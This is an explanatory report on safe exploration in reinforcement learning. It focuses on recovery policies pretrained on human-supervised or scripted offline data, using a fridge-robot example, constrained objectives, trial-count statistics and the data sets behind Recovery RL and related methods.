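# Recovery policies pretrained under human supervision and the problem of safe exploration in reinforcement learning

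## Reinforcement learning, exploration and the two-policy arrangement

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to behave by acting and receiving numerical rewards for the results. The agent starts out knowing little about which actions earn high rewards, so it has to try them, and on a physical robot some of those trials break things. One way to limit the damage is to add a second controller, called a recovery policy, that takes over when the first is about to cause harm. In the designs most relevant to this report, the recovery policy learns before the robot starts exploring, from data that people produced or supervised.

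*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If the robot tips the carton over, the carton may break. Someone then has to wipe up the milk and replace the carton, and the robot learns nothing in the meantime. Most of the definitions below use this example.

### The learning problem

Most work on reinforcement learning describes the problem as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes a state s and chooses an action a. For the fridge robot, the state might be a camera image together with the gripper's position, and an action might be moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. The environment, which the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines as everything outside the agent, then produces a new state s′ and a reward r. One such step, recorded as (s,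 a, s′, r), is called a transition. Outcomes can be random, so the same push may slide the carton on one occasion and tip it on another. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

A policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. In the work discussed here, the policy is nearly always a neural network, and learning means adjusting its weights.

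The reward encodes the job. In a simulated task close to the milk carton, a gripper has to lift a red block out from among other blocks. Thananjeyan and colleagues set the reward at −1 for every step until the gripper had lifted the block, and at 0 from then on. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a robot that takes 20 steps to grasp the carton has a return of about −12.8, and one that takes 10 steps has a return of about −8.0, so the quicker robot scores better.

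The action-value function Q(s, a) is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. It obeys a simple recursion:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the policy chooses in the next state. Because of this recursion, an algorithm can learn the function from single transitions, without waiting for the end of each attempt. It moves the estimate for (s, a) towards the reward that the robot just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. Many algorithms train a network of this kind, called a critic, alongside the policy, and shift the policy towards actions to which the critic gives a high value.

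### Exploration

Early in training the critic's estimates are close to meaningless, so an agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would keep repeating whichever action happened to get a high estimate first. Exploration means taking actions whose value the agent has not yet learned.

The simplest way to explore is to pick a completely random action with some small probability. Robot movements are continuous, so designers often add random noise to the chosen movement. If the policy outputs a move of two centimetres to the left, for example, the gripper might move 2.3. A third method rewards the agent for being unpredictable. Soft actor-critic (SAC) maximises task reward plus a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained their task-learning policies with SAC and kept the weight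 of the bonus at 0.2 throughout. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026), a more recent design for robots that handle objects, lets the algorithm tune the weight towards a target level of entropy.

None of these methods accounts for what a trial might break. Symmetric noise is as likely to push the gripper into the carton as away from it. The robot can't avoid the objects either, because it has to touch them to learn much of what it needs. In the block task, it learned to nudge the red block away from its neighbours before grasping it, which involved touching things that could topple.

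### Whose data, and when

Reinforcement learning algorithms differ in whose actions they can learn from. An on-policy algorithm assumes that the current version of the policy generated the data, so it discards experience after a few updates and collects more. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses one such algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to teach simulated robots to walk and run. Off-policy algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), can also learn from actions that another policy chose. They keep past transitions in a replay buffer and reuse them, so they need fewer interactions with the environment (*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

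If a second controller sometimes moves the fridge robot's arm, the log contains actions that the learning policy did not choose. An on-policy algorithm that treats those actions as the policy's own computes a biased update. Daneshmand and colleagues devote much of their work to correcting that bias.

Offline data exist before the agent starts learning in its environment. During online learning, the agent acts, records what happens and updates its policy from the results. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes off-policy algorithms, which often keep collecting data while they learn, from offline algorithms, which collect no further data. A robot arm that trains with SAC as it moves is learning off-policy and online.

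Recovery methods usually have an offline and an online phase. Thananjeyan and colleagues first train the recovery policy on offline data, then keep updating it online. Shithil and Liu train theirs only offline. They argue that practising recoveries on a real robot means exploring very close to failure.

### Adding a limit on violations

Maximising return alone can lead to the wrong behaviour. In the block task, an attempt, or episode, ends as soon as any block topples, and Thananjeyan and colleagues treat this as a move to a state where the reward stays at zero. If this rule is taken literally, a robot that topples a block on its first step gets a return of −1, far better than the −12.8 for a successful 20-step lift. The designer could subtract a penalty for toppling, but would then have to decide how many seconds of delay are as bad as a broken carton.

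A constrained Markov decision process leaves the reward alone and adds a separate limit. The designer declares certain events unacceptable and calls them constraint violations. A binary signal c marks them: c is 1 in a violating state and 0 otherwise. In the block simulation c becomes 1 when any object has tilted by at least 15 degrees, and the same test would suit a milk carton. On real hardware the signal has to come from sensors or people, and Shithil and Liu list force thresholds, keep-out regions and failure annotations as possible sources. The problem is then to find the policy that solves

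maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

subject to the expected value of c₀ + γ_risk c₁ + γ_risk² c₂ + … ≤ ε_risk

γ_risk is a second discount factor, used only for violations, and ε_risk is the limit. Since a violation ends the episode, at most one c in the sum can equal 1. With γ_risk set to 1, the left-hand side of the inequality is therefore the probability that the robot tips the carton during the attempt. With a smaller γ_risk, distant violations count for less. At 0.85, a value that Thananjeyan and colleagues used in the block task, a topple that is certain to happen five steps from now contributes 0.44. Researchers therefore call the left-hand side a "discounted probability" of violation.

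The general theory allows costs of any size, but Thananjeyan and colleagues use only a binary signal because designers can supply one more easily. It is simpler to say whether a carton has fallen, for example, than to grade how badly things are going.

The formula describes the policy that the designer wants at the end of training. It does not limit how many cartons the robot tips during training, which may be the number that matters for a physical robot. It also allows the robot some risk, which some researchers reject. Daneshmand and colleagues want as few falls as possible, and do not want to let the robot fall more often, even within a limit, in order to run faster. Shithil and Liu write down the risk limit but, instead of solving the constrained problem directly, use the limit to check each action before the robot carries it out.

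### Learning by copying

A robot can also learn a policy without any reward. In behaviour cloning, a person performs the job, for instance by steering the arm remotely, while the robot records the state and the action at every step. A network is then trained on these records by supervised learning, with the state as the input and the person's action as the label. Training raises the probability that the network gives to the recorded action in the recorded state. This fitting requires no exploration, so no carton falls over during it.

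The weakness of cloning is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those met later. A skilled demonstrator keeps the carton upright, so the training data contain no example of what to do with a leaning one. If the clone makes a small error and the carton leans a little, the clone's next error is likely to be larger. Demonstrations meant to teach recovery therefore have to begin where something has already started to go wrong. Shithil and Liu's operators started from states close to failure and steered the robot back to low-risk ones.

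### The arrangement in five steps

The two-policy arrangement uses separate networks for doing the task and staying safe. The task policy learns to maximise the task reward, and the recovery policy takes over near danger to steer the agent back to a safer situation. Thananjeyan and colleagues' version would work as follows for the fridge robot.

1. Collect offline data. A person steers the arm among the cartons, or writes a simple script that does so, and deliberately tips some of them over. The log holds transitions with the violation signal attached, (s, a, s′, c). It need not contain a single carton that made it out of the fridge.
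2. Train the safety critic. This network resembles an action-value function, except that it predicts violations where an ordinary critic predicts reward: it estimates the discounted probability of a future violation after a given action in a given state.
3. Train the recovery policy. Using the same data, it learns to choose actions for which the safety critic predicts low risk.
4. Let the task policy explore. It proposes an action at each step and learns with a standard algorithm such as SAC. Its objective contains no safety term.
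5. Hand over when the predicted risk is high. The safety critic scores each proposed action before the arm moves, and if the score exceeds a set risk threshold, the robot carries out the recovery policy's action in its place.

The robot runs the composite policy, which is the task policy with these replacements. Steps 4 and 5 repeat throughout online learning, and Thananjeyan and colleagues keep training all three networks on the new experience.

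The first step involves violations because someone tips cartons on purpose. This limited number of controlled accidents is meant to prevent a larger number of uncontrolled ones later.

Other designs change particular steps. Shithil and Liu use a safety critic that also estimates how well the training data support its prediction, and they hand control to the recovery policy when the risk is high or the support is weak. Daneshmand and colleagues replace the safety critic with a safe region that the designer specifies around the robot's normal upright posture, and the recovery policy acts whenever the robot is outside it. In the fridge example, a safety critic could stop a violent jerk of the arm while the carton was still upright, whereas a region defined by tilt would have no effect until the carton had leaned past the chosen angle. But the region needs no training data, and anyone can check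 where it ends.

### Two meanings of "supervised"

Saying that a recovery policy learned "under human supervision" may mean that a person controlled, scripted or watched the robot while it gathered data. It may also suggest supervised learning, in which the policy fits labelled examples of the right action. How the data is collected and which training algorithm is used are separate choices, so a recovery policy may involve either kind of supervision, both or neither.

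The recovery policy of Thananjeyan and colleagues involves human supervision only in the sense of oversight. They write that the offline data can come from "human defined policies or under human supervision", and in their experiments they used simple scripted controllers. The recovery policy learned by reinforcement learning to reduce the safety critic's prediction, without labels for the correct actions. They did use supervised learning in their physical experiment, to train a network that supplied the signal c by classifying whether the robot was in collision from its sensor readings and joint positions.

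Shithil and Liu use both human demonstrations and predicted risk to train a recovery policy. People steered the robot through the recoveries. The training objective rewards low predicted risk, and a behaviour-cloning term keeps the policy close to what those people did.

Daneshmand and colleagues' recovery policies use neither supervised learning nor human supervision. Each learned in simulation with SAC, without demonstrations, to stand up and stay stable from heavily randomised starting positions. Their task policy, however, does learn partly from labels. An extra term in its objective trains it to copy the recovery policy's actions from successful recoveries, so the labels come from a machine. The same technique could produce a recovery policy by cloning a controller that an engineer designed by hand, which would be supervised learning with no person overseeing the data.

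## Why exploration has to be limited

The case for limiting exploration is that a reinforcement learning agent has to try actions whose results it does not know, and some of those actions do irreversible harm. An agent with no prior information about its environment can find out which ones only by taking them.

### The premises

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) mention a way around the first premise in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*: if an expert demonstrates near-optimal behaviour, the agent may have little or no need to explore. García and Fernández (2015) are less hopeful in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that only copies is limited by the quality of the demonstrations, and one that tries to improve on them soon reaches states that no demonstration covers. So the first premise is weak unless the robot has to do better than its teachers.

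How far the second premise holds depends on the environment. A bad action in a video game loses some points, but a robot helicopter may crash, and a badly controlled industrial plant can do even more damage. Amodei and colleagues' main example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

García and Fernández state the third premise most directly when they say that an agent exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label the state as undesirable. The random methods described earlier do nothing to prevent this. Other methods treat unfamiliar actions as good until proven otherwise, which draws the agent towards the actions it knows least about. Amodei and colleagues add that methods which follow one exploratory plan over many steps could be more dangerous than random noise. Noise moves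 the milk carton back and forth, but a consistent plan could push it off the shelf.

The third premise is also the easiest to avoid, because few agents have to start from nothing. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. A tiny amount of prior knowledge is enough to choose the book. García and Fernández conclude that an agent in a high-risk environment cannot completely avoid undesirable states without some knowledge from outside its own trials. Pretraining a recovery policy on offline data can give the agent some of that knowledge before it explores.

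### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose that pushing the carton from a certain angle tips it over with unknown probability p, and that the pushes are independent of each other. The probability of n pushes in a row without a tip is (1 − p)ⁿ. A designer wants to conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 1%. This takes a clean run so long that it would happen at most 5% of the time if p were 1%:

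0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The robot therefore needs 299 pushes without a single tip. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If an event never occurs in n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence bound on its probability is about 3/n. Setting 3/n to 1% gives 300 trials.

The robot may tip a carton during the 300 trials. If p is exactly 1%, it tips three on average. Even if p is 0.1%, a tenth of the limit the designer set, it has about a one in four chance of tipping at least one, and then it needs more trials to reach the same conclusion.

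A 1% risk per step is also high for a robot that takes many steps. An attempt of 100 steps would end in a violation 63% of the time. To keep the risk of the whole attempt near 1%, the risk per step has to be about 0.01%. By the rule of three, showing that the risk is that low takes 30,000 trials without a violation.

These figures are for one action in one situation. A neural network pools experience from similar situations, so the robot does not need a new set of trials for every gripper position. However, pooling gives misleading estimates if the situations are less alike than they look, and consecutive steps on one robot are rarely independent.

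Prior information can reduce the number of trials needed much further. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) describe radiologists who give 167 patients a new contrast agent and see no serious reactions. By the rule of three, the risk could be as high as 1.8%. But an older agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Suppose the radiologists expected the new agent to carry about the same risk, and thought it 95% likely that the risk was below 0.75%. Combining this expectation with the 167 cases gives an upper bound of 0.11%. Reaching that bound by the rule of three alone would take about 2,700 patients without a serious reaction.

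Recordings of earlier pushes could serve the same purpose for the fridge robot as the older agent's record. But this prior information could be wrong. Winkler and colleagues show that even priors statisticians commonly treat as neutral give very different results when data are scarce. After 20 trials without a failure, their upper bounds on the failure rate range from almost zero to 13%. So early in training, a robot's estimate of its own safety may mostly reflect what its designers assumed or what its offline data happened to contain.

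### Four costs of a violation

A violation can have several kinds of consequences, which a simple count of violations does not distinguish. The first is damage to the robot or to whatever it hits. How much this matters depends on the price of the parts.

Exploration can also harm people. Daneshmand and colleagues note that a falling robot can injure a bystander, and no gain in learning speed makes up for that. A technical limit on exploration may not be enough to prevent such harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) examines two accidents involving self-driving cars, in an industry that advertises its use of data from deployed vehicles to refine its algorithms. In one case, the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". The paper attributes both accidents mainly to people failing to engage with a safety feature, and less to how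 the feature worked. A recovery policy could fail in the same way if its operators switched it off or ignored how often it had to act.

The third problem is that the robot loses learning time while it waits for someone to clean up. Suppose an attempt at the fridge takes one minute, one attempt in ten tips a carton, and cleaning up takes five minutes. Ten attempts and one cleanup then take 15 minutes, and the robot spends a third of that time waiting. If only one attempt in a hundred tips a carton, the robot waits about 5% of the time. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore present safety during learning as a way to learn more efficiently as well as to prevent damage.

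The fourth reason is the labour of cleaning up and resetting the scene. This is easy to overlook in a simulator, where a reset takes one line of code, but on hardware it can limit how many attempts a laboratory can make.

### Actions that cannot be undone

A tipped carton is only a nuisance, because someone can replace it. Mistakes that cannot be undone are more serious, and *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) analyzes them formally.

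Many exploration algorithms have been proven to explore efficiently, but most of the proofs assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that from any state the agent can reach any other state by following some policy. Informally, this means that every mistake can eventually be undone. The assumption fails for a helicopter learning to fly, because once it crashes, no sequence of rotor commands will get it back into the air.

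An environment is ergodic if every state can be reached from every other state. A robot working alone at a fridge is not in an ergodic environment, because it cannot put spilt milk back into the carton. If a person resets the scene after each spill, the robot can always start again and the environment is effectively ergodic, except that resetting the scene cannot undo an injury.

Requiring the agent to be certain of getting back would rule out nearly everything, since some small chance of an accident always remains. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let the user choose a probability δ, the safety level. An exploring policy is δ-safe if some return policy π_r exists for which

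expected probability that π_r reaches s₀ from s_T ≥ δ

Here s₀ is a home state and s_T is the agent's state when exploration stops, at a time the agent does not know in advance. The expectation covers chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works. For the helicopter, δ is the probability that it can land safely when its operator calls it back, perhaps because it is short of fuel.

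The return policy is similar to a recovery policy, but its goal is harder to achieve because it must bring the agent all the way back to its starting state. Thananjeyan and colleagues consider a full reset impractical in many tasks, and require the recovery policy only to reach a nearby state where the risk is acceptable.

Moldovan and Abbeel also show why some simpler definitions of safety fail, such as requiring only that a way back exists. An agent might come to a valley with a single exit, equally likely to be on the left or on the right, where a wrong turn is fatal. A way out certainly exists, but the agent should not enter because it cannot determine which way to turn. Their definition rules out entering by requiring a single return policy that works across the possibilities.

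Planning with the average of everything the agent believes about its environment is another shortcut that can fail. In a simulated exploration of Mars, a rover restricted in this way did as badly as a rover with no restriction, even at a safety level of 0.98. This matters for any method that relies on a learned estimate of risk, because a single best guess can hide how little the agent knows. That is one reason Shithil and Liu check how well the training data support each prediction.

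Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check efficiently. Every policy that meets the stricter condition is also δ-safe if the agent's beliefs are sound, but some δ-safe policies fail it. In one small example, the stricter condition overestimated the probability of failure by a factor of two.

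This method and its successors all need prior information. The agent must be able to draw conclusions about places it has not visited, as the rover does when it measures the height of the ground ahead before driving onto it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes an algorithm that explores cautiously outwards from an initial set of points known to be safe, which somebody has to supply.

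### From hand-written rules to a second policy

Safe exploration already had a sizeable literature by 2016, when Amodei and colleagues called it arguably the most studied of the five accident problems in their paper. They sorted the problems into three groups. In the first, the designer has chosen the wrong objective. In the second, the objective is right but impractical to evaluate often. They put safe exploration in the third, where the objective is right but the agent causes harm by acting on too little knowledge, so a perfect reward function would not solve the problem.

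"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes that engineers often prevent dangerous exploration with a fixed rule. A helicopter's software, for example, might override the learning policy and climb whenever the aircraft gets too close to the ground. This works well if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. The paper argues that designers probably could not list every failure in advance for an agent that runs a power grid or searches for survivors after a disaster.

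One of their proposals is close to the two-policy arrangement. Given a trusted policy and a model of the environment, the agent may take any action from which the trusted policy could recover. For example, the helicopter may dive towards the ground as long as the trusted policy can still pull it out in time. The proposal assumes the trusted policy and the model are already available, whereas Recovery RL sets out to learn a substitute for both from data.

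In their survey, García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning methods into those that change what the agent maximises and those that change how it explores. Recovery policies belong mainly to the second group. The survey also explains why a task policy that starts from good demonstrations can't safely be left to explore alone. Once it starts to improve on the demonstrations, it enters states it has no information about, and the probability of damage rises sharply. The agent therefore still needs to be restrained after pretraining ends.

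### Could a penalty do the same job?

A simpler remedy would be to subtract a fixed amount λ from the reward whenever a violation occurs:

R′ = R − λC

where C is the violation signal. The agent then maximises R′ with any standard algorithm, and nobody has to build a second policy.

The penalty has no effect on learning until the first carton tips over, however large λ is. Before then, C is 0 in every transition the robot has recorded, so R′ is identical to R. Even after that, one violation is rarely enough to learn from. García and Fernández point out that methods which penalise the probability of reaching an error state have to visit such states repeatedly to estimate that probability. Their examples of error states are helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies.

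A designer could address this by training on offline data that already contain violations, so that the penalty influences the policy before the robot moves. But the policy would then learn about the danger from the data, and the designer would have accepted the argument for collecting such data beforehand.

Choosing λ is a separate difficulty. In the block task, as calculated earlier, a careful 20-step lift has a return of −12.8 and a fast 10-step one −8.0. Suppose the fast method topples a block on its first step in one attempt out of ten. Its expected return is then

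0.9 × (−8.0) + 0.1 × (−1 − λ) ≈ −7.3 − 0.1λ

The careful method scores higher only if λ is greater than about 55. With λ at 20, which may look severe next to a penalty of 1 per step, the best policy topples a block in one of every ten attempts. To work this out, the designer has to know in advance how risky the fast method is.

García and Fernández also object that penalties distort the agent's value estimates, which then no longer accurately reflect how useful an action is for the task. A separate safety critic leaves the task reward unchanged. In Thananjeyan and colleagues' experiments, this approach did better than earlier methods that combined reward and safety in one objective.

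### Could the robot make its mistakes in simulation?

Simulation is the stronger of the two replies, because a violation in a simulator does almost no harm. Daneshmand and colleagues observe that recent methods learn capable walking controllers from hundreds of thousands of simulated episodes. Each fall during that training would wear or damage a physical robot.

The gap between the simulator and the real environment limits what training in simulation can achieve. Suppose the simulated shelf is slightly more slippery than the real one. A firm push near the top of the carton makes it slide in simulation but tip over in the kitchen. The robot has learned a dangerous action, and its training in simulation gave it no reason to doubt that action. Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, since no simulator captures every complex situation.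 Daneshmand and colleagues add that policies often perform best when trained directly on the task they will later carry out, and that further training on real robots has become common.

A good record in simulation also doesn't remove the need for the trials counted earlier. A designer who wants 95% confidence that the real failure rate is below 1% still needs about 300 attempts at a real fridge without a failure, unless there are grounds for treating the simulated record as evidence about real performance. If there are, the designer can use that record in the same way as the history of the older contrast agent. How much weight it deserves depends on how closely the simulator matches the kitchen, and checking that requires measurements in the real kitchen.

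Simulation is therefore best seen as another source of prior information, often cheaper than human supervision. Amodei and colleagues suggest learning about danger in simulation and then exploring more conservatively in reality. Daneshmand and colleagues also got their recovery policies from simulation. Human-supervised data are better where simulators are poor, for instance with liquids, soft objects and cluttered shelves. With either source, the exploration that follows still has to be limited.

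### When the limit is too tight

Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars experiment shows the benefits and drawbacks that limiting exploration can have. They simulated a rover on a real map of a 2 km by 1 km area. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it was much easier to enter a crater than to leave it. They let it explore for 15,000 steps and used entropy to measure how far its uncertainty about the terrain fell.

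| Required probability of being able to return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the restricted rovers, the one with the loosest limit learned almost five times as much as the one with the tightest. At a safety level of 1.0, the rover could not explore. These are single figures from one map, so the exact ratios mean little, but Moldovan and Abbeel also found in many randomly generated grid worlds that safety constraints increased the area explored. The best safety level depends on how serious it would be to lose the robot. At 0.70, the operator accepts up to a 30% chance that the robot cannot get back, which may be reasonable for a cheap drone but is hard to justify for a mission with only one rover.

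Penalties can also be too large. In the block task, a robot that never moves receives a reward of −1 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.95 its return is −20. Suppose the designer sets λ to 1,000, and even the careful lift has a 1% chance of toppling a block on its first step. The expected return of attempting the lift is then about −22.7, so the best policy is to stand still, which is safe but doesn't lift the red block.

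Methods that plan for the worst possible outcome have the same problem. García and Fernández describe a test in a simulated world with a cliff and random outcomes, where one such method's extreme pessimism did more harm than good. They similarly criticize methods with an explicit limit, because the designer has to choose the threshold and can easily set it too high or too low. A recovery policy with a low risk threshold takes over often. If it takes over every time the gripper approaches a block, the task policy never learns that a gentle nudge is harmless.

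## The data collected under human supervision

A safety critic can distinguish a harmless nudge from a dangerous push only if its training data contain both. Before the agent starts exploring, someone must therefore decide which situations to record and how to produce the dangerous ones without serious damage.

The data consist of transitions (s, a, s′, c), where c is the violation signal. They do not need to include the task reward, because neither the safety critic nor the recovery policy uses it.

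### Three kinds of recording

Violation examples record a safety violation and the steps that led to it. At the fridge, one might begin with the gripper ten centimetres from an upright carton and end with the carton on its side. The safety critic learns to recognise danger from these examples. Balakrishna (2022), in *Scalable Supervision for Safe and Efficient Online Robot Learning*, calls them negative demonstrations and collects them on the grounds that an agent needs some idea of unsafe behaviour before it can avoid it.

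Recovery demonstrations begin close to a failure and end in a safer state. For example, an operator might start with a carton leaning against the gripper and ease the gripper back until the carton stands upright. These demonstrations show how to get out of danger, which violation examples usually don't, because in them the robot continues until something falls.

Task demonstrations show the task being done successfully, and they mainly help the task policy. In the block task, the reward stays the same until the gripper has lifted the red block, so a robot that moves at random can't tell from the reward whether it is getting closer. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore gave every algorithm they tested on this task 1,000 transitions of successful lifting, which they used to pretrain the task policy's critic. They supplied no task demonstrations for their simple navigation tasks, where the reward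 was the negative distance to the goal and so rose with each step toward it.

Shithil and Liu collected all three kinds of data. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected no recovery demonstrations, so their recovery policy had to learn from violation examples which actions were safer.

### Why successful demonstrations are a poor substitute

Successful demonstrations are the least destructive kind to collect, but they are close to useless for training the safety critic. A successful attempt contains no violation, so c is 0 in every transition. A critic that predicts zero risk for every action in every state fits such data perfectly, and it would allow any push the task policy proposed. A recovery policy trained to minimise predicted risk would then learn nothing, because all actions would get the same score.

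Copying the demonstrator doesn't solve the problem either, because of distribution shift. A recovery policy takes over mostly in states that a skilled demonstrator avoids, so a policy cloned from successful demonstrations would mostly act in states outside its training data.

Successful attempts alone can provide some safety if anything unfamiliar is treated as unsafe. Several algorithms in Balakrishna's thesis take this approach. They use successful attempts to learn a set of states from which the robot can confidently be expected to finish the job, then keep exploration close to that set and enlarge it as more attempts succeed. Shithil and Liu mention FAIL-Detect, a failure detector that learns only from successful attempts and raises an alarm when the robot's behaviour departs from them.

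This approach requires breaking fewer cartons in advance, but unfamiliar actions are often harmless. If every demonstrator reached for the carton from the left, a careful approach from the right would look as suspicious as swinging the arm through the shelf. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that learning about violations directly gives the robot a larger safe region to explore. Shithil and Liu object that detectors of unfamiliar actions mainly monitor the robot and don't supply a corrective action.

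### Staging accidents

Staged accidents can be much milder than the ones they are meant to prevent. Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of a glass in an early draft of Recovery RL. A person collecting data could gently tip the glass over, while a robot exploring by itself might knock it off the table and shatter it.

Because the violation signal is binary, a glass that tips over intact gets the same label, 1, as a glass that breaks, so minor accidents can supply the labels in place of damaging ones. However, gentle tipping involves slow movements, and the critic has to extrapolate from them to fast ones. That is reasonable as long as a harder push in the same direction is at least as dangerous. But a fast arm can also topple a glass by jolting the table, and recordings of gentle pushes contain no examples of that.

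Scripted controllers produced the data in the experiments. People chose which accidents to stage and wrote the programs that caused them, but nobody steered the robot into the obstacles by hand. Thananjeyan and colleagues offer human supervision as another option, but their results don't show whether human operators would produce better or worse data than the scripts.

In the navigation tasks, the agent has to reach a goal without touching obstacles or walls. The script worked as follows.

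1. Place the agent at a random position.
2. Steer it towards the nearest obstacle.
3. Record every transition, with c = 1 where the agent is in a violating state.
4. Repeat from a new random position.

The random starting positions matter because, in two of the navigation tasks, the agent always begins an attempt close to the same point, about 50 units from the goal. Recordings made only from there would cover a small part of the map.

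The block tasks needed a different script because driving the gripper at a block may leave it in a good position to grasp the block. A proportional controller guided the gripper towards the red block, issuing commands in proportion to the remaining distance so that the gripper slowed as it approached. Once the gripper was close enough that it was likely to topple the block, the script added Gaussian noise to the commands, which are random offsets that are usually small and occasionally large. The same controller produced the task demonstrations, with an added rule that opened and closed the gripper near the block.

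The physical experiment used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot adapted for research. The robot had to bring the tip of its instrument to within 2 mm of a target without touching red 3D-printed obstacles. The script again placed the tip at random and guided it to the nearest obstacle.

The table gives the size of each data set. Object Extraction is the block task described earlier. The Dynamic Obstacle version adds a second arm that moves back and forth through the workspace, and touching that arm also counts as a violation. In Image Maze, the agent receives camera images instead of its coordinates.

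| Task | Transitions | Transitions with a violating state | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Object Extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Object Extraction (Dynamic Obstacle) | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Image Maze | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Physical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

Most of the data consist of movements without violations. The critic needs these too, both for contrast and to learn which steps tend to come before a violation. The share of violations is lowest in Object Extraction, probably because the gripper has to travel to the blocks first and doesn't always topple one. In a maze, by contrast, a wall is nearly always close by.

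"A limited number of controlled accidents" can still be a lot of accidents. If each recording stopped at the first violating state, the physical robot hit an obstacle 649 times before it began to learn its task. Thananjeyan and colleagues describe the robot as expensive and its arms as delicate, so it mattered that the collisions were deliberate. A violation can also be defined so that it does no damage. In a second experiment on the same robot, the instrument only had to stay out of an invisible zone in the middle of the workspace, and Thananjeyan and colleagues report that collecting 10,000 transitions took around three hours.

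### Recoveries steered by people

People were much more directly involved in collecting Shithil and Liu's data, with operators steering the recoveries by remote control. The simulated tasks were to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and to fit a square nut onto a peg. In the hardware task, a robot arm had to plug a USB connector into a motherboard without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas. Recovery there could mean backing away from an unintended contact or freeing a stuck arm.

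Shithil and Liu recorded 150 such recoveries for each simulated task and 200 for the USB task. These numbers are fairly small because a recovery is short and local. The recovery policy only has to reach a position from which the task policy can continue, without inserting the connector itself. They argue that this narrower range of states and actions lets the policy learn from fewer demonstrations than the full task would need.

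Shithil and Liu trained the task policy on separate data, 50 successful demonstrations of the whole task. They used another 100 recorded attempts, 50 successful and 50 failed, only to set the thresholds at which the recovery policy takes over, and trained no network on them. The failed attempts are essential because with successes alone they could measure how often a threshold causes needless interventions, but not how many failures it misses. Each task therefore requires at least 50 failures beyond those used to train the safety critic.

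People also labelled the failures on the real robot. In simulation, the program can detect a dropped block because it has access to the position of every object. On hardware, an annotator marked the first time step at which a failure occurred, and every later step in that recording counted as unsafe. This takes one judgement per failed recording, whereas labelling each step separately could take up to 120. However, every step before the mark is labelled 0, including the bad movement that made the failure unavoidable, so training has to propagate the risk back from the marked step to that movement.

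The size of these data is hard to compare with the table above because Shithil and Liu count whole trajectories, while Thananjeyan and colleagues count transitions. An attempt at the USB task lasts at most 120 steps, so 200 recoveries of that length would contain 24,000 transitions, though most recoveries were probably shorter. Shithil and Liu also don't give the total number of failures used to train the safety critic in their main experiments. Their method takes more skilled human work per recording, but it isn't clear whether it needs more failures.

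### How many transitions are enough

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested how far they could shrink the offline data in Object Extraction. Their method still did well with 1,000 transitions instead of 20,000, but it did significantly worse with fewer than that. If the 1,000 transitions had the same share of violations as the full set, they contained about 18 violating states.

That number is encouragingly small, especially since leaving out pretraining altogether made the results much worse. But the safety critic and the recovery policy continued to train online in this test, so the robot's own experience, including any new violations, could make up for some of what the smaller data set lacked. The result therefore suggests how much offline data the robot needs for a good start, but it is much weaker evidence of how much the robot would need if it relied on that data alone.

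Object Extraction was also a favourable task, because every violation is an object tilting too far and the staged accidents all happened close to the red block, where the robot would later work. A kitchen robot that could spill, crush, drop or burn things would presumably need examples of each. I expect the amount of data needed to depend more on the number of distinct ways to fail than on the length of the log.

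### Accidents that nobody staged

Coverage is the extent to which the data include the situations the robot will later meet. A large data set can have poor coverage. For example, ten thousand recordings of cartons pushed over from the front contain no information about a carton that falls because the gripper caught its cap as it withdrew.

Staged data can only include accidents that somebody thought to stage or that a script happened to cause. Amodei and colleagues raised a similar objection to hand-written safety rules, which work only if the designers can list the possible failures in advance. Recordings improve on rules in that nobody has to describe exactly when a carton will tip, and a network can generalise from the recorded pushes to similar ones. But if a type of accident is missing from the recordings, the network may have nothing similar to generalise from.

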